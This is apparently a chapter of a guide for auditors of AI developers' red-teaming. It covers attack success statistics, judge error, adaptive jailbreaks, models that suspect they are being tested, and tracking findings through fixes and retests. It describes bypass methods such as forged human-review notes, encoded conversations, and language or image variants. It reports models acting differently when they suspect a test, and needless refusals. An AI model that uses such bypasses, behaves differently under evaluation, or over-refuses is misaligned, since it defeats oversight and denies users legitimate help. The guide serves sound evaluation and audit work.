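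### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A limit of 1 per cent sounds reassuring, but it applies to a single attempt. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The developer's clean result therefore does not rule out an attacker who has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If each try had a 5.5 per cent chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. The developer might answer that it would suspend the account long before the hundredth try, which is a good answer if its account monitoring works. The auditor can ask for evidence that it does, including against someone who uses several accounts.

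Independence between attempts matters here too, but a lack of it can help the defender. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is again 1 per cent, but an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding.

When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are, the average success rate for a single try stayed at roughly 20 per cent except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose steadily as the answers became more random, because many requests went from having almost no chance of working to having a small one. An auditor who sees only the average would miss this, so the developer should keep the results for each request.

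### How much the judge gets wrong

Judges sometimes miss successful attacks and sometimes count failed attacks as successes. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. Gao's figures imply that the people labelled 45 per cent of the responses harmful and that a classifier built for the task labelled 53 per cent harmful. Three general-purpose language models labelled 36, 8 and 3 per cent harmful. Of the responses that people had labelled harmful, these models identified 65, 17 and 6 per cent. The three models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a developer with a stronger judge may do much better. But all four judges judged the same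 responses, so the differences came entirely from the judging.

If the auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

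Suppose the invented developer also runs 2,600 automated attempts to get help with cyberattacks, and its judge counts 130 successes, or 5 per cent. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98:

(0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78 ≈ 0.038

The true success rate is about 3.8 per cent, or 100 of the 2,600 attempts. The judge caught 80 of those 100. It also wrongly counted 50 of the 2,500 failed attacks, or 2 per cent, as successes. Because failures were so much more common, those 50 errors made up more than a third of the 130 successes it reported. If no attack had worked, this judge would still have reported a success rate of about 2 per cent.

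### Regrading a blind sample

The auditor estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people regrade some of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The auditor should also hide the model version and attack method, since a grader who knows a response came from the newest model may expect it to be safe. Two graders separately apply the written definition of success, and a rule agreed in advance settles their disagreements. In Gao's study, two annotators passed a calibration round, then labelled 80 responses without seeing each other's answers and agreed on 75.

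The sample has to include responses that the judge marked as failures. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and found that automated judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. To save effort, they labelled only responses that an initial judge had marked as harmful, so their study cannot show how many successes that judge missed. A developer that rechecks only its reported successes will also miss those errors, so rechecking can only lower its reported rate.

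For the cyberattack exercise, the auditor regrades all 130 reported successes and finds that 80 are real. It also regrades a random sample of 494 of the 2,470 reported failures and finds four successes. The sample is one-fifth of the reported failures, so the auditor multiplies four by five and estimates that the judge missed 20 successes. The judge's estimated sensitivity is therefore 80/100, or 0.80, and its estimated specificity is 2,450/2,500, or 0.98. An auditor who forgot to multiply would calculate sensitivity as 80/84, or 0.95, which is much too high.

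A count of four is consistent with the judge having missed anywhere from about 5 to 50 successes in all. Its sensitivity could therefore lie between roughly 62 and 94 per cent, and the true success rate between about 3.3 and 5 per cent. The auditor should publish that range. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a less reliable judge, it took about 200 human-labelled responses to get a range narrower than ten percentage points, however many responses the judge had graded.

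Ranges that ignore judge error can be badly misleading. In one comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), they never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased. An auditor also can't safely reuse earlier estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's errors may differ between models, and that corrections from small labelled samples can be unstable. The auditor should regrade responses from the model and type of attack that the claim concerns.

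Judge error also weakens a clean result. If the judge in the fraud exercise catches 80 per cent of successes, the 1 per cent limit for independent attempts rises to 1/0.80, or 1.25 per cent. With the least sensitive judge in Gao's study, it would rise to about 17 per cent.

False alarms inflate the success rate when a team tries each request many times and counts any success. Suppose a model refuses a request 100 times, and the judge has a 2 per cent chance of misreading each refusal as a success. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Schwinn and colleagues found that such errors accounted for a disproportionate share of the reported success of an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. When a rate counts the best of many tries, the auditor should therefore have a person read the answers the judge counted as successes.

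### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

These limits apply only to attempts like the ones the team made. Many teams reuse a fixed set of published attacks, which takes little effort and makes it easy to compare releases. But developers can train their models on published attacks and adjust their filters to block them. An attacker who sees those attacks fail will try something else, so a low rate on the old set overstates how safe the model is.

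*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used adaptive attacks, in which a person or program revises each prompt after seeing how the system responded. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. For one defence that involved extra training, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with a fixed set of attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.

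They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected group of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case. On the evidence of 2025, then, a clean automated test cannot replace testing by skilled people.

These attackers had generous computing budgets, and some of them could see a filter's confidence scores or knew how the defence worked. Ordinary customers lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop less sophisticated attackers. Their success rates show that a determined attacker can break a defence, but they don't measure how often anyone will.

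*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one against several defences. The adaptive attack again succeeded more often, though the size of the gap varied. On one small model the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the fixed attack and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive one, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

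A fixed attack may also be too weak to test a safeguard. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one such attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time with no added defence, so any filter placed in front of that model would have seemed nearly perfect. The auditor should therefore also ask for the success rate with the safeguard switched off.

Refusals can also make an attack success rate misleading. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did well against one adaptive attack largely because it declined to engage with the requests. It had become less robust to persuasive wording, even among the prompts it answered. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will have a lower attack success rate, so the auditor should also check how often it refuses harmless ones.

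The time experts need to get round a system's safeguards can be a more useful measure than the attack success rate, which stays at 100 per cent if they eventually succeed against every system. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase.

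The auditor can tell from the transcripts whether the hypothetical developer's testers adapted their prompts. If they did, their later prompts will reflect the model's earlier refusals. If all 300 prompts were written before the first one was run, the developer tested a fixed set and should say so in the system card.

### Forecasting rare failures

A model in public use may answer billions of queries, so a failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen often. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They measured each query's probability of producing a failure, not only whether it produced one. Two queries that produced no failure in a test may have very different chances of producing one later, perhaps one in a million and one in 100.

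They found that if the worst query's probability of working is written as 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries in a test grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a one in 1,000 chance of working (k = 3) and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100 chance (k = 2), k has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, k will be 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a probability of about 5 per cent, and 0.89 for the worst of 100,000, a probability of about 13 per cent. In practice the researchers fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

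Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the misuse risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure. For the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

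If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, though that may be precise enough to show that a model needs more work before release. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The invented developer could not apply the method to its 300 failures because it drew only one answer to each prompt and has no probabilities. It would have to draw many answers to each prompt, or use the model's internal probabilities to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was.

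### Models that suspect a test

Test results carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. The institute published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

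A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would in real use, but the suspicion could distort a result in either direction. The model might refuse a request that it would grant to a customer, or grant one because it thinks the situation is artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. The company was surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests gave some help in comparing models even where the rates did not carry over.

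Developers rarely publish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic's judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

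More attempts would not solve this problem, because all of them could be unrepresentative in the same way. Excluding the attempts in which the model suspected a test doesn't work well either. If the invented developer's model suspected a test in 96 per cent of the 300 attempts, only 12 would remain, and 12 clean attempts support an upper limit of 22 per cent on the attack success rate. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those 12 without saying so in its output. The auditor can ask whether the team put the same requests into realistic conversations, with the system prompt and tools that customers get, and whether the results changed.

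### Wording to accept and wording to reject

UK AISI provides a useful example of how to report results like these. When it counted attempts by AI models to cheat in its tests, it checked its automated monitor against cases that people had found by hand. UK AISI described its figures as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss some attempts.

For the invented developer's fraud exercise, the auditor can calculate a limit of 5.5 per cent from the 300 attempts, which came from 30 families with an assumed correlation of 0.5. If the judge catches 80 per cent of successes, the limit rises to 5.5/0.80, or about 7 per cent.

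| Wording to reject | Wording to accept |
|---|---|
| "The model is resistant to fraud." | "Our judge found no successes in 300 attempts to get help with fraud from the final version." |
| "The attack success rate is zero." | "For similar attempts, we estimate a success rate below about 7 per cent. This allows for repeated wording and for successes that our judge misses." |
| "Criminals cannot use the model for fraud." | "We used a fixed set of prompts and tried each one once. We did not test attackers who adapt or keep trying." |
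| "The model is safer than the ninth release." | "The ninth release faced different prompts, so we cannot compare the two rates." |
| "Customers can expect the same results." | "The model often suspected a test, and we do not know how this affected its answers." |

The 7 per cent estimate needs a note giving the assumed correlation and the size of the regraded sample, so that a reader who doubts either can recalculate it. If the developer has no basis for the correlation and has never checked its judge, the auditor should reject the estimate as well and accept only the count of 300 attempts.

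## Following findings to their fixes and retests

The invented developer's managers track its 120 findings on a dashboard, which shows 114 (95 per cent) as closed. "Closed" could mean that an independent tester attacked the repaired model and failed, or only that an engineer marked the finding as closed. To find out which, the auditor traces individual findings through the register, where the developer lists each finding and what happened to it.

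### The life of a finding

A developer can respond to a finding with a fix, which is meant to remove the weakness, or with a mitigation, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. The developer can also accept the risk or reject the finding as mistaken.

| Step | Evidence the auditor needs | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The prompt, the answer, the model version and the full transcript | A tester mentions the weakness in a chat and nobody enters it |
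| Rated | The severity, the reason for it, the rater's name and any earlier ratings | Somebody lowers the rating just before release |
| Assigned | A named owner who can change the model or its safeguards | The owner has left, or lacks the authority to make the change |
| Given a deadline | The original date and the reason for each extension | Managers keep moving the date, so the finding is never late |
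| Fixed or mitigated | The change, and the date it reached customers | An engineer repairs a test copy but not the product |
| Accepted | A signed decision by somebody with the authority to make it | The launch goes ahead and everybody treats that as acceptance |
| Rejected | The reason, and the tester's reply | The team merges the finding into another one that it only resembles |
| Retested | Transcripts of new attacks by somebody other than the fixer | The fixer tries the old prompt once |
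| Closed | The retest result or the signed acceptance | The fixer writes "done" |

Software can do much of the first step. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns each successful attack into a record with a severity rating, a score for how fully the model complied, the best prompt, the answer and a link to the whole conversation. The platform derives the severity from the score and the type of harm, so an auditor could recalculate it to look for ratings that someone later changed by hand. The developer would still have to add an owner, a deadline and a retest to each record.

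The auditor needs the register's edit history as well as its current contents. Suppose a finding has a 30-day deadline, a manager extends the deadline three times by 30 days each, and an engineer closes the finding on day 115. The current entry would show the finding as closed five days early, even though it was closed 85 days after the original deadline.

Merging findings can also hide an unfinished repair. If one tester gets a fake invoice by typing a request and another gets one by uploading a picture, the developer may reasonably treat these as a single weakness. But if it then repairs only the typed route, the second attack disappears from the register while it still works. The auditor should therefore have somebody retest each of the original findings separately.

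### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic publishes a register for a related kind of work. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company and its partners use Claude models to look for security flaws in software. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source programs to the people who maintain the code. These flaws are in ordinary software and somebody else has to fix them, so the register is not evidence of how Anthropic handles findings about its own models. It is a useful example of a well-designed register and of how far fixes can fall behind findings.

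Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company first publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding's details, so that anybody can check the details against it when they are published later. The company never removes a hash, and it dates any later withdrawal of a published finding. It also keeps separate severity ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. A red team could send its auditor a hash of each finding on the day the team records it. At the end of the year, the auditor would then notice if a recorded finding was missing or had changed, but not if the team had never recorded it.

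Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in the ledger of findings, with 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

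*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the gap between 629 and 217 to a difference in definitions. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. An auditor who finds two such totals in a developer's records should report both and explain the difference.

On either count, flaws were found faster than they were fixed. In May, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) quoted 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were patched. The number without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458 in less than six months, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the difficulty of fixing flaws, compared with finding them, "a major challenge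 for cybersecurity". A developer that automates its red teaming could have the same problem. If a program adds 100 valid findings a week and the engineers can repair 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, however good the repairs are.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a harsher comparison, between 11,813 new findings since September and 15 new fixes. But most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, and some reports were only days old. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws reported at least 90 days ago that now have a fix. An auditor can calculate the same share from a red team's register, so that a burst of new findings or a quiet month doesn't distort how quickly the engineers seem to fix flaws.

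VulnCheck also noted that the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate only when it matches another of its own findings, so the rise is better evidence of double counting than of delay. The company stopped counting the duplicates and explained in a note why three of its totals had fallen since October. An auditor should look for notes like this whenever a developer's totals change.

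The ledger also shows why a severity rating may be lowered for good reason. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, against 51.3 per cent for maintainers. Maintainers rate only some of the flaws, so the two percentages may cover different sets, but Claude probably did overstate severity. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity objected that Anthropic published the ratings without the measurements behind them, so outsiders could not tell which rating was right. In a red-team register, the auditor should ask who changed a rating, when and why. A downgrade by an independent expert a month before release is more credible than one by a product manager three days before the release committee meets.

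Engineers may also reject findings in good faith. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, published 34 reports he had received from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting assessment. If a developer's engineers reject many findings, the red team may be reporting weak ones. The auditor can read a sample of the rejections and ask the original testers whether they agree.

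Garrity also noticed that maintainers seemed to have patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them, perhaps because somebody else had found them. For any register, an auditor should check that a supposed fix came after the version in which the testers found the weakness. If it came before, that fix did not work.

### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

A programmer can usually find the code that causes a flaw, fix it, and add an automatic test that fails if the flaw returns. A language model's flaws cannot be traced to lines of code in this way, so the developer can only train the model further or change the safeguards around it. Sinha and colleagues argue that red teams should expect some weaknesses in AI models to be unpatchable, and should recommend designs that have several layers of protection and do not depend on a perfectly secure model.

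A fix may block the wording that testers reported without removing the underlying weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a narrow fix and a broad one. Government testers got past an early filter by adding a false note that a person had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. They also encoded harmful conversations so that the filter missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The broad fix gives more reason to expect that similar attacks will fail, but someone still has to try them. After the narrow fix, an auditor would want to know whether a false note from a lawyer or a safety officer still worked.

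Later training can also bring a weakness back. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive versions of models on whether their code worked and whether it was also secure. With 50 attempts per task, the gap between the two success rates widened in the middle versions of three model families and later narrowed, so comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the setback. The study covers insecure code, not attacks on safeguards, and doesn't establish the cause. But it cites research showing that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety more in some categories than in others. A developer therefore needs to repeat its retests on every release, even if nobody meant to change the behaviour being tested.

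OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds. Quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 requires for AI agents, would be too infrequent for a developer that releases a new model every month.

A fix can also make a model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results on biology questions for four successive models, tested without the product's filters.

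| Model | Safe responses to severe requests | Harmless requests that the model did not needlessly refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0 per cent | 84.8 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1 per cent | 69.6 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8 per cent | 91.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3 per cent | 98.9 per cent |

A retest needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 10 to about 4 per cent, but needless refusals doubled from about 15 to 30 per cent. An auditor who saw only the rate of unsafe responses would have called this a clear success. By GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals had almost disappeared and unsafe responses had risen slightly, to nearly 6 per cent. The trade-off is not inevitable, since GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at answering harmless questions and almost as safe. OpenAI also reports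 that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures.

### What a retest should include

The tester should start by repeating the original attack. The number of attempts needed depends on how often the attack used to work. If it worked half the time, a single failure is weak evidence of a repair, because the attack would have failed half the time without one. The chance of five independent failures in a row without a repair is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the attack worked one time in ten, the tester would need 29 independent failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

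Even 29 failures would show only that the old prompt works less often. To test the weakness itself, a tester has to write new variants that keep the attacker's aim and basic trick but change the details. Suppose the model wrote a fake invoice when a user said it was for training accountants. The tester might say the invoice is a prop for a film, ask in Spanish, put the request in an uploaded file or spread it over five messages. The tester should also ask for a genuine invoice, to check that the model still helps honest customers.

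The person who made a fix should not write the attack variants used to retest it, or see them before the retest. They know what the fix covers and will tend to try attacks it already handles, and they usually want the work to be finished. If they see the variants first, they can also train the model to refuse them. The developer should keep some variants unseen for testing later versions and replace them as engineers learn what they are.

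The auditor also needs to know which safeguard stopped the attack. OpenAI used automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 Sol and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With the product's safeguards in place, the attacker solved 10 per cent of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI added further mitigations. With blocking switched off, the attacker solved 83 per cent using the same jailbreak. The protection seems to have come mainly from blocking, so a register should list it as a mitigation that works only while blocking is on. OpenAI reported the fall to zero only "for this attack", not for variants of it.

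### Who confirmed OpenAI's fixes

In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

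CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An early severity rating can therefore be too low, and several minor findings may add up to a serious one. A register should let testers raise a rating and link findings that an attacker could combine.

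CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day but does not mention an independent retest. NIST's short statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements and does not mention a retest either. CAISI may well have checked the fix privately, but from the public evidence an auditor could record only that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws. To verify the fix, the auditor would need the time of CAISI's report, the time the repair reached users, and transcripts of later attempts at the attacks. For an attack that had worked half the time, even five failed attempts would be evidence that the fix worked.

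From May 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then attacked them again after OpenAI strengthened them. Over several months, the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. These repeated rounds are better evidence than a single repair because outsiders with inside knowledge tried to beat each new version. The testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

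In a later round, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version it was given, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also reports that the final set-up blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. That is relevant evidence, but it does not show whether the institute's own attack, or a variant of it, would still have worked. The right entry in a register would be "changed, awaiting independent retest".

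Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. An auditor would ask for the list of findings, how OpenAI defined "mitigated", and who repeated each attack after the fix. If a tester submitted a finding on the last day, the auditor should check whether OpenAI had time to do more than block the reported prompt.

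### The invented developer's register

The hypothetical developer still lists six findings as open, all below critical severity, so its dashboard shows all 20 critical findings as closed. The auditor examines the evidence for all 20.

| What the auditor finds | Critical findings |
|---|---|
| A fix and an independent retest | 14 |
| Closure on the fixer's word | 3 |
| Acceptance by somebody without authority | 2 |
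| No evidence of what happened | 1 |

The developer has therefore verified 14 of the 20 fixes (70 per cent). The three engineers who closed their own findings may have fixed them properly, so the auditor should call these fixes unverified rather than failed. A successful retest now would be reassuring, but it would not meet the developer's criterion, which requires a retest before release.

The 14 independent retests used only the prompts in the original findings. The auditor has a new tester run each original prompt and 20 variants of it on the latest release. These tests reopen four findings. In two of them, the model refuses in English but complies in Spanish. In the third, it refuses a typed request but follows the same instructions in a picture. In the fourth, even the original prompt works again.

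The tester then runs the successful attacks on saved copies of the repaired versions. The Spanish prompts and the picture work there too, so those three fixes never covered the whole weakness. The fourth attack fails on the repaired version, so the fix worked at first and a later change undid it. Retesting with better variants would have exposed the first three problems before release, but the developer would have caught the fourth only by repeating its retests on later versions.

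That leaves 10 of the 20 critical findings with fixes that have held up. The auditor should say that these fixes "withstood the variants we tried", because even if the attempts were independent, 20 failed variants per finding are still compatible with similar attempts succeeding up to about 14 per cent of the time.

The dashboard correctly showed that 95 per cent of entries were closed, but 94 of the 114 closed entries were for less serious findings. The developer could have left all 20 critical findings open and still reported 83 per cent closed by closing the other 100. The developer should report each severity level separately and distinguish closed entries from fixes verified by someone other than the person who closed the entry.

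The total of 20 critical findings also depends on the ratings. The finding downgraded by a product manager before the seventh release is one of the six still open. If the written definition supports the tester's original rating, there were 21 critical findings, and the developer's fixes held up for 10 of them, or 48 per cent. The auditor should report this figure separately until someone independent has settled the rating.

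### Who may accept a remaining risk

Majumdar and colleagues observe that an organisation does not have to address every risk its red team identifies. Some weaknesses do little harm, and some fixes would make a product much less useful. But whoever decides to accept a weakness should have the authority to do so and be accountable for the consequences. The engineer who failed to fix the problem and the manager whose bonus depends on the launch are both poor choices.

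A written acceptance should describe the weakness and the harm it could cause, list the safeguards the developer is relying on, and give the reasons for not fixing the weakness. It should also have an expiry date. An acceptance that made sense for a chatbot may not make sense once the model can send email, and one that relies on a filter should lapse if somebody switches the filter off. The auditor checks that whoever signed the acceptance did so before the release and had seen both the tester's and the fixer's accounts of the finding.

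In the invented register, a product manager accepted one critical finding and the head of engineering accepted the other. The developer's procedure lets its chief safety officer accept findings below critical but requires a fix for every critical one, so nobody had the authority to accept these two, however good the reasons.

Under such a strict rule, staff who can neither fix a critical finding in time nor accept it have to delay the release or lower the rating, and lowering the rating is easier. Staff might rate findings more honestly if the developer let the chief executive accept a critical risk in writing and required immediate notice to the board. Critics could object that this would make a firm promise discretionary. Both concerns are reasonable, but an auditor can inspect a signed exception much more easily than a misleading rating. The developer would have to change its written procedure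 first, and the change could not excuse the two earlier acceptances.

OpenAI separates advice from the decision. For GPT-5.6, an internal report on safeguards informed a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group and then the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. An auditor would want separate, dated documents for the recommendation and the decision, with the decision-maker named. If the two differ, the decision-maker should have recorded why.

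### What the release committee and the board knew

The auditor checks whether open findings reached the people who approved a release. The auditor uses the edit history to reconstruct the register as it stood on the day of the decision, because somebody may have closed or downgraded findings since. The auditor then lists every finding that was open, accepted, or closed without an independent retest, and looks for each serious one in the papers the approvers received.

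The committee's papers for the invented developer's seventh release listed no unresolved critical findings. That matched the register on 16 March but not on 12 March, the day before the downgrade. The committee saw only current ratings, so it had no way to notice the change. Its papers should therefore include every rating lowered since its last meeting, with the tester's objections. For GPT-5.5, an auditor would check whether the Safety Advisory Group could see from the internal report that the British institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards.

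A committee that accepts minor findings one at a time may miss a combination like the one CAISI found. The committee doesn't need to read every transcript, but someone on the red team should tell it which accepted weaknesses an attacker could combine.

The board needs less detail but should be able to see whether problems are piling up. The White House accord makes a board committee responsible for ensuring that companies fix the issues they identify, and a committee cannot do that if it receives only the 95 per cent figure. The invented developer's board should see that fixes for 10 critical findings have held up, four findings have reopened, three fixes lack an independent retest, staff accepted two risks without authority, and nobody can account for the last finding. It should also see how long each unresolved finding has been overdue, counting from its original deadline.

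The auditor compares the board's papers with the register for the same date and then reads the minutes. If the board asked for the four reopened weaknesses to be fixed within 30 days, the register should list new owners, deadlines and retests. If the minutes record only that the board "noted" the report, the auditor can confirm that the board received it but has no evidence that anybody acted on it.

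## Judging deviations and reporting the conclusion

The invented developer's engineers closed three critical findings on their own assurance that the problems were fixed, and its testers spent most of one exercise attacking the wrong version. Other deviations were trivial. The auditor has to judge how serious each deviation is before writing a conclusion, because a list ordered by date would leave readers to work out which ones mattered.

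### When a deviation matters

A deviation is serious if it could have changed a release decision. It is more worrying if its cause could produce similar deviations, and less worrying if the developer found it, corrected it and told the people who had relied on the result.

The auditor should set the threshold for a serious deviation before seeing the evidence, to avoid adjusting it to suit the results. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which covers audits of large online platforms, requires this. It defines the "materiality threshold" as the point beyond which deviations, "individually or aggregated", would reasonably affect the auditor's conclusions. For the invented developer, the auditor treats a deviation as serious if it left a risk area without an independent test of the final version, left a critical finding without a retest, or made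 a published result misleading. Smaller deviations count as serious together if they affect more than 5 per cent of the relevant records.

Suppose the procedure gives testers five working days to file a report after each exercise, and one fraud report arrives three days late. The auditor compares the dates of all 240 reports and finds that six, or 2.5 per cent, were late. All six reached the release committee before it met, and the developer's monthly check had already caught five of them. This is a minor deviation that belongs in an appendix. It would have been serious if a late report had contained a critical finding and arrived the day after the committee approved the release.

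The version mismatch in the seventh release is serious. The committee saw a 3 per cent success rate for cyberattacks, but the rate for the version it was approving was 9 per cent. Nobody can know whether the correct figure would have changed the decision, but a member who saw it could reasonably have wanted more testing before voting.

To find out whether the mismatch was isolated, the auditor traces one exercise for each of the 60 combinations of release and risk area. If it finds no other mismatch, the error was isolated, but its probable cause could produce the same error again, because any tester could copy the wrong version code from the account settings and no later check would catch it. The developer also missed the error, so the system card is still wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed its mismatch over GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers could judge the difference themselves.

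Closing a critical finding without a retest is a serious deviation. Suppose a tester got the developer's agent to delete a customer's files. An engineer changed the model and marked the finding as closed, and the committee approved the release believing the weakness was fixed. Engineers closed two other critical findings the same way, because the register lets them close their own work and managers didn't notice. If a retest now shows that the fix works, the auditor should say so, but the deviation remains serious because the committee took a risk it didn't know about.

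### Four possible conclusions

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each criterion.

| Conclusion | When to use it | Example from the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The auditor found no serious deviation | All 60 combinations of release and risk area had an exercise |
| Met with exceptions | The developer usually followed the rule, but readers need to know about particular failures | One of the 60 exercises traced had attacked mostly the wrong version |
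| Not met | Failures were too common or too grave for readers to rely on the rule | Six of 20 critical findings had no fix confirmed by an independent retest |
| Unable to conclude | The auditor lacks the evidence to decide either way | The developer has deleted the serving logs for most of the year |

A conclusion of "met with exceptions" can be fair for the year as a whole but still mislead someone who uses only the model from the seventh release. The auditor should therefore name the affected releases and state that the developer did not meet the version criterion for the seventh.

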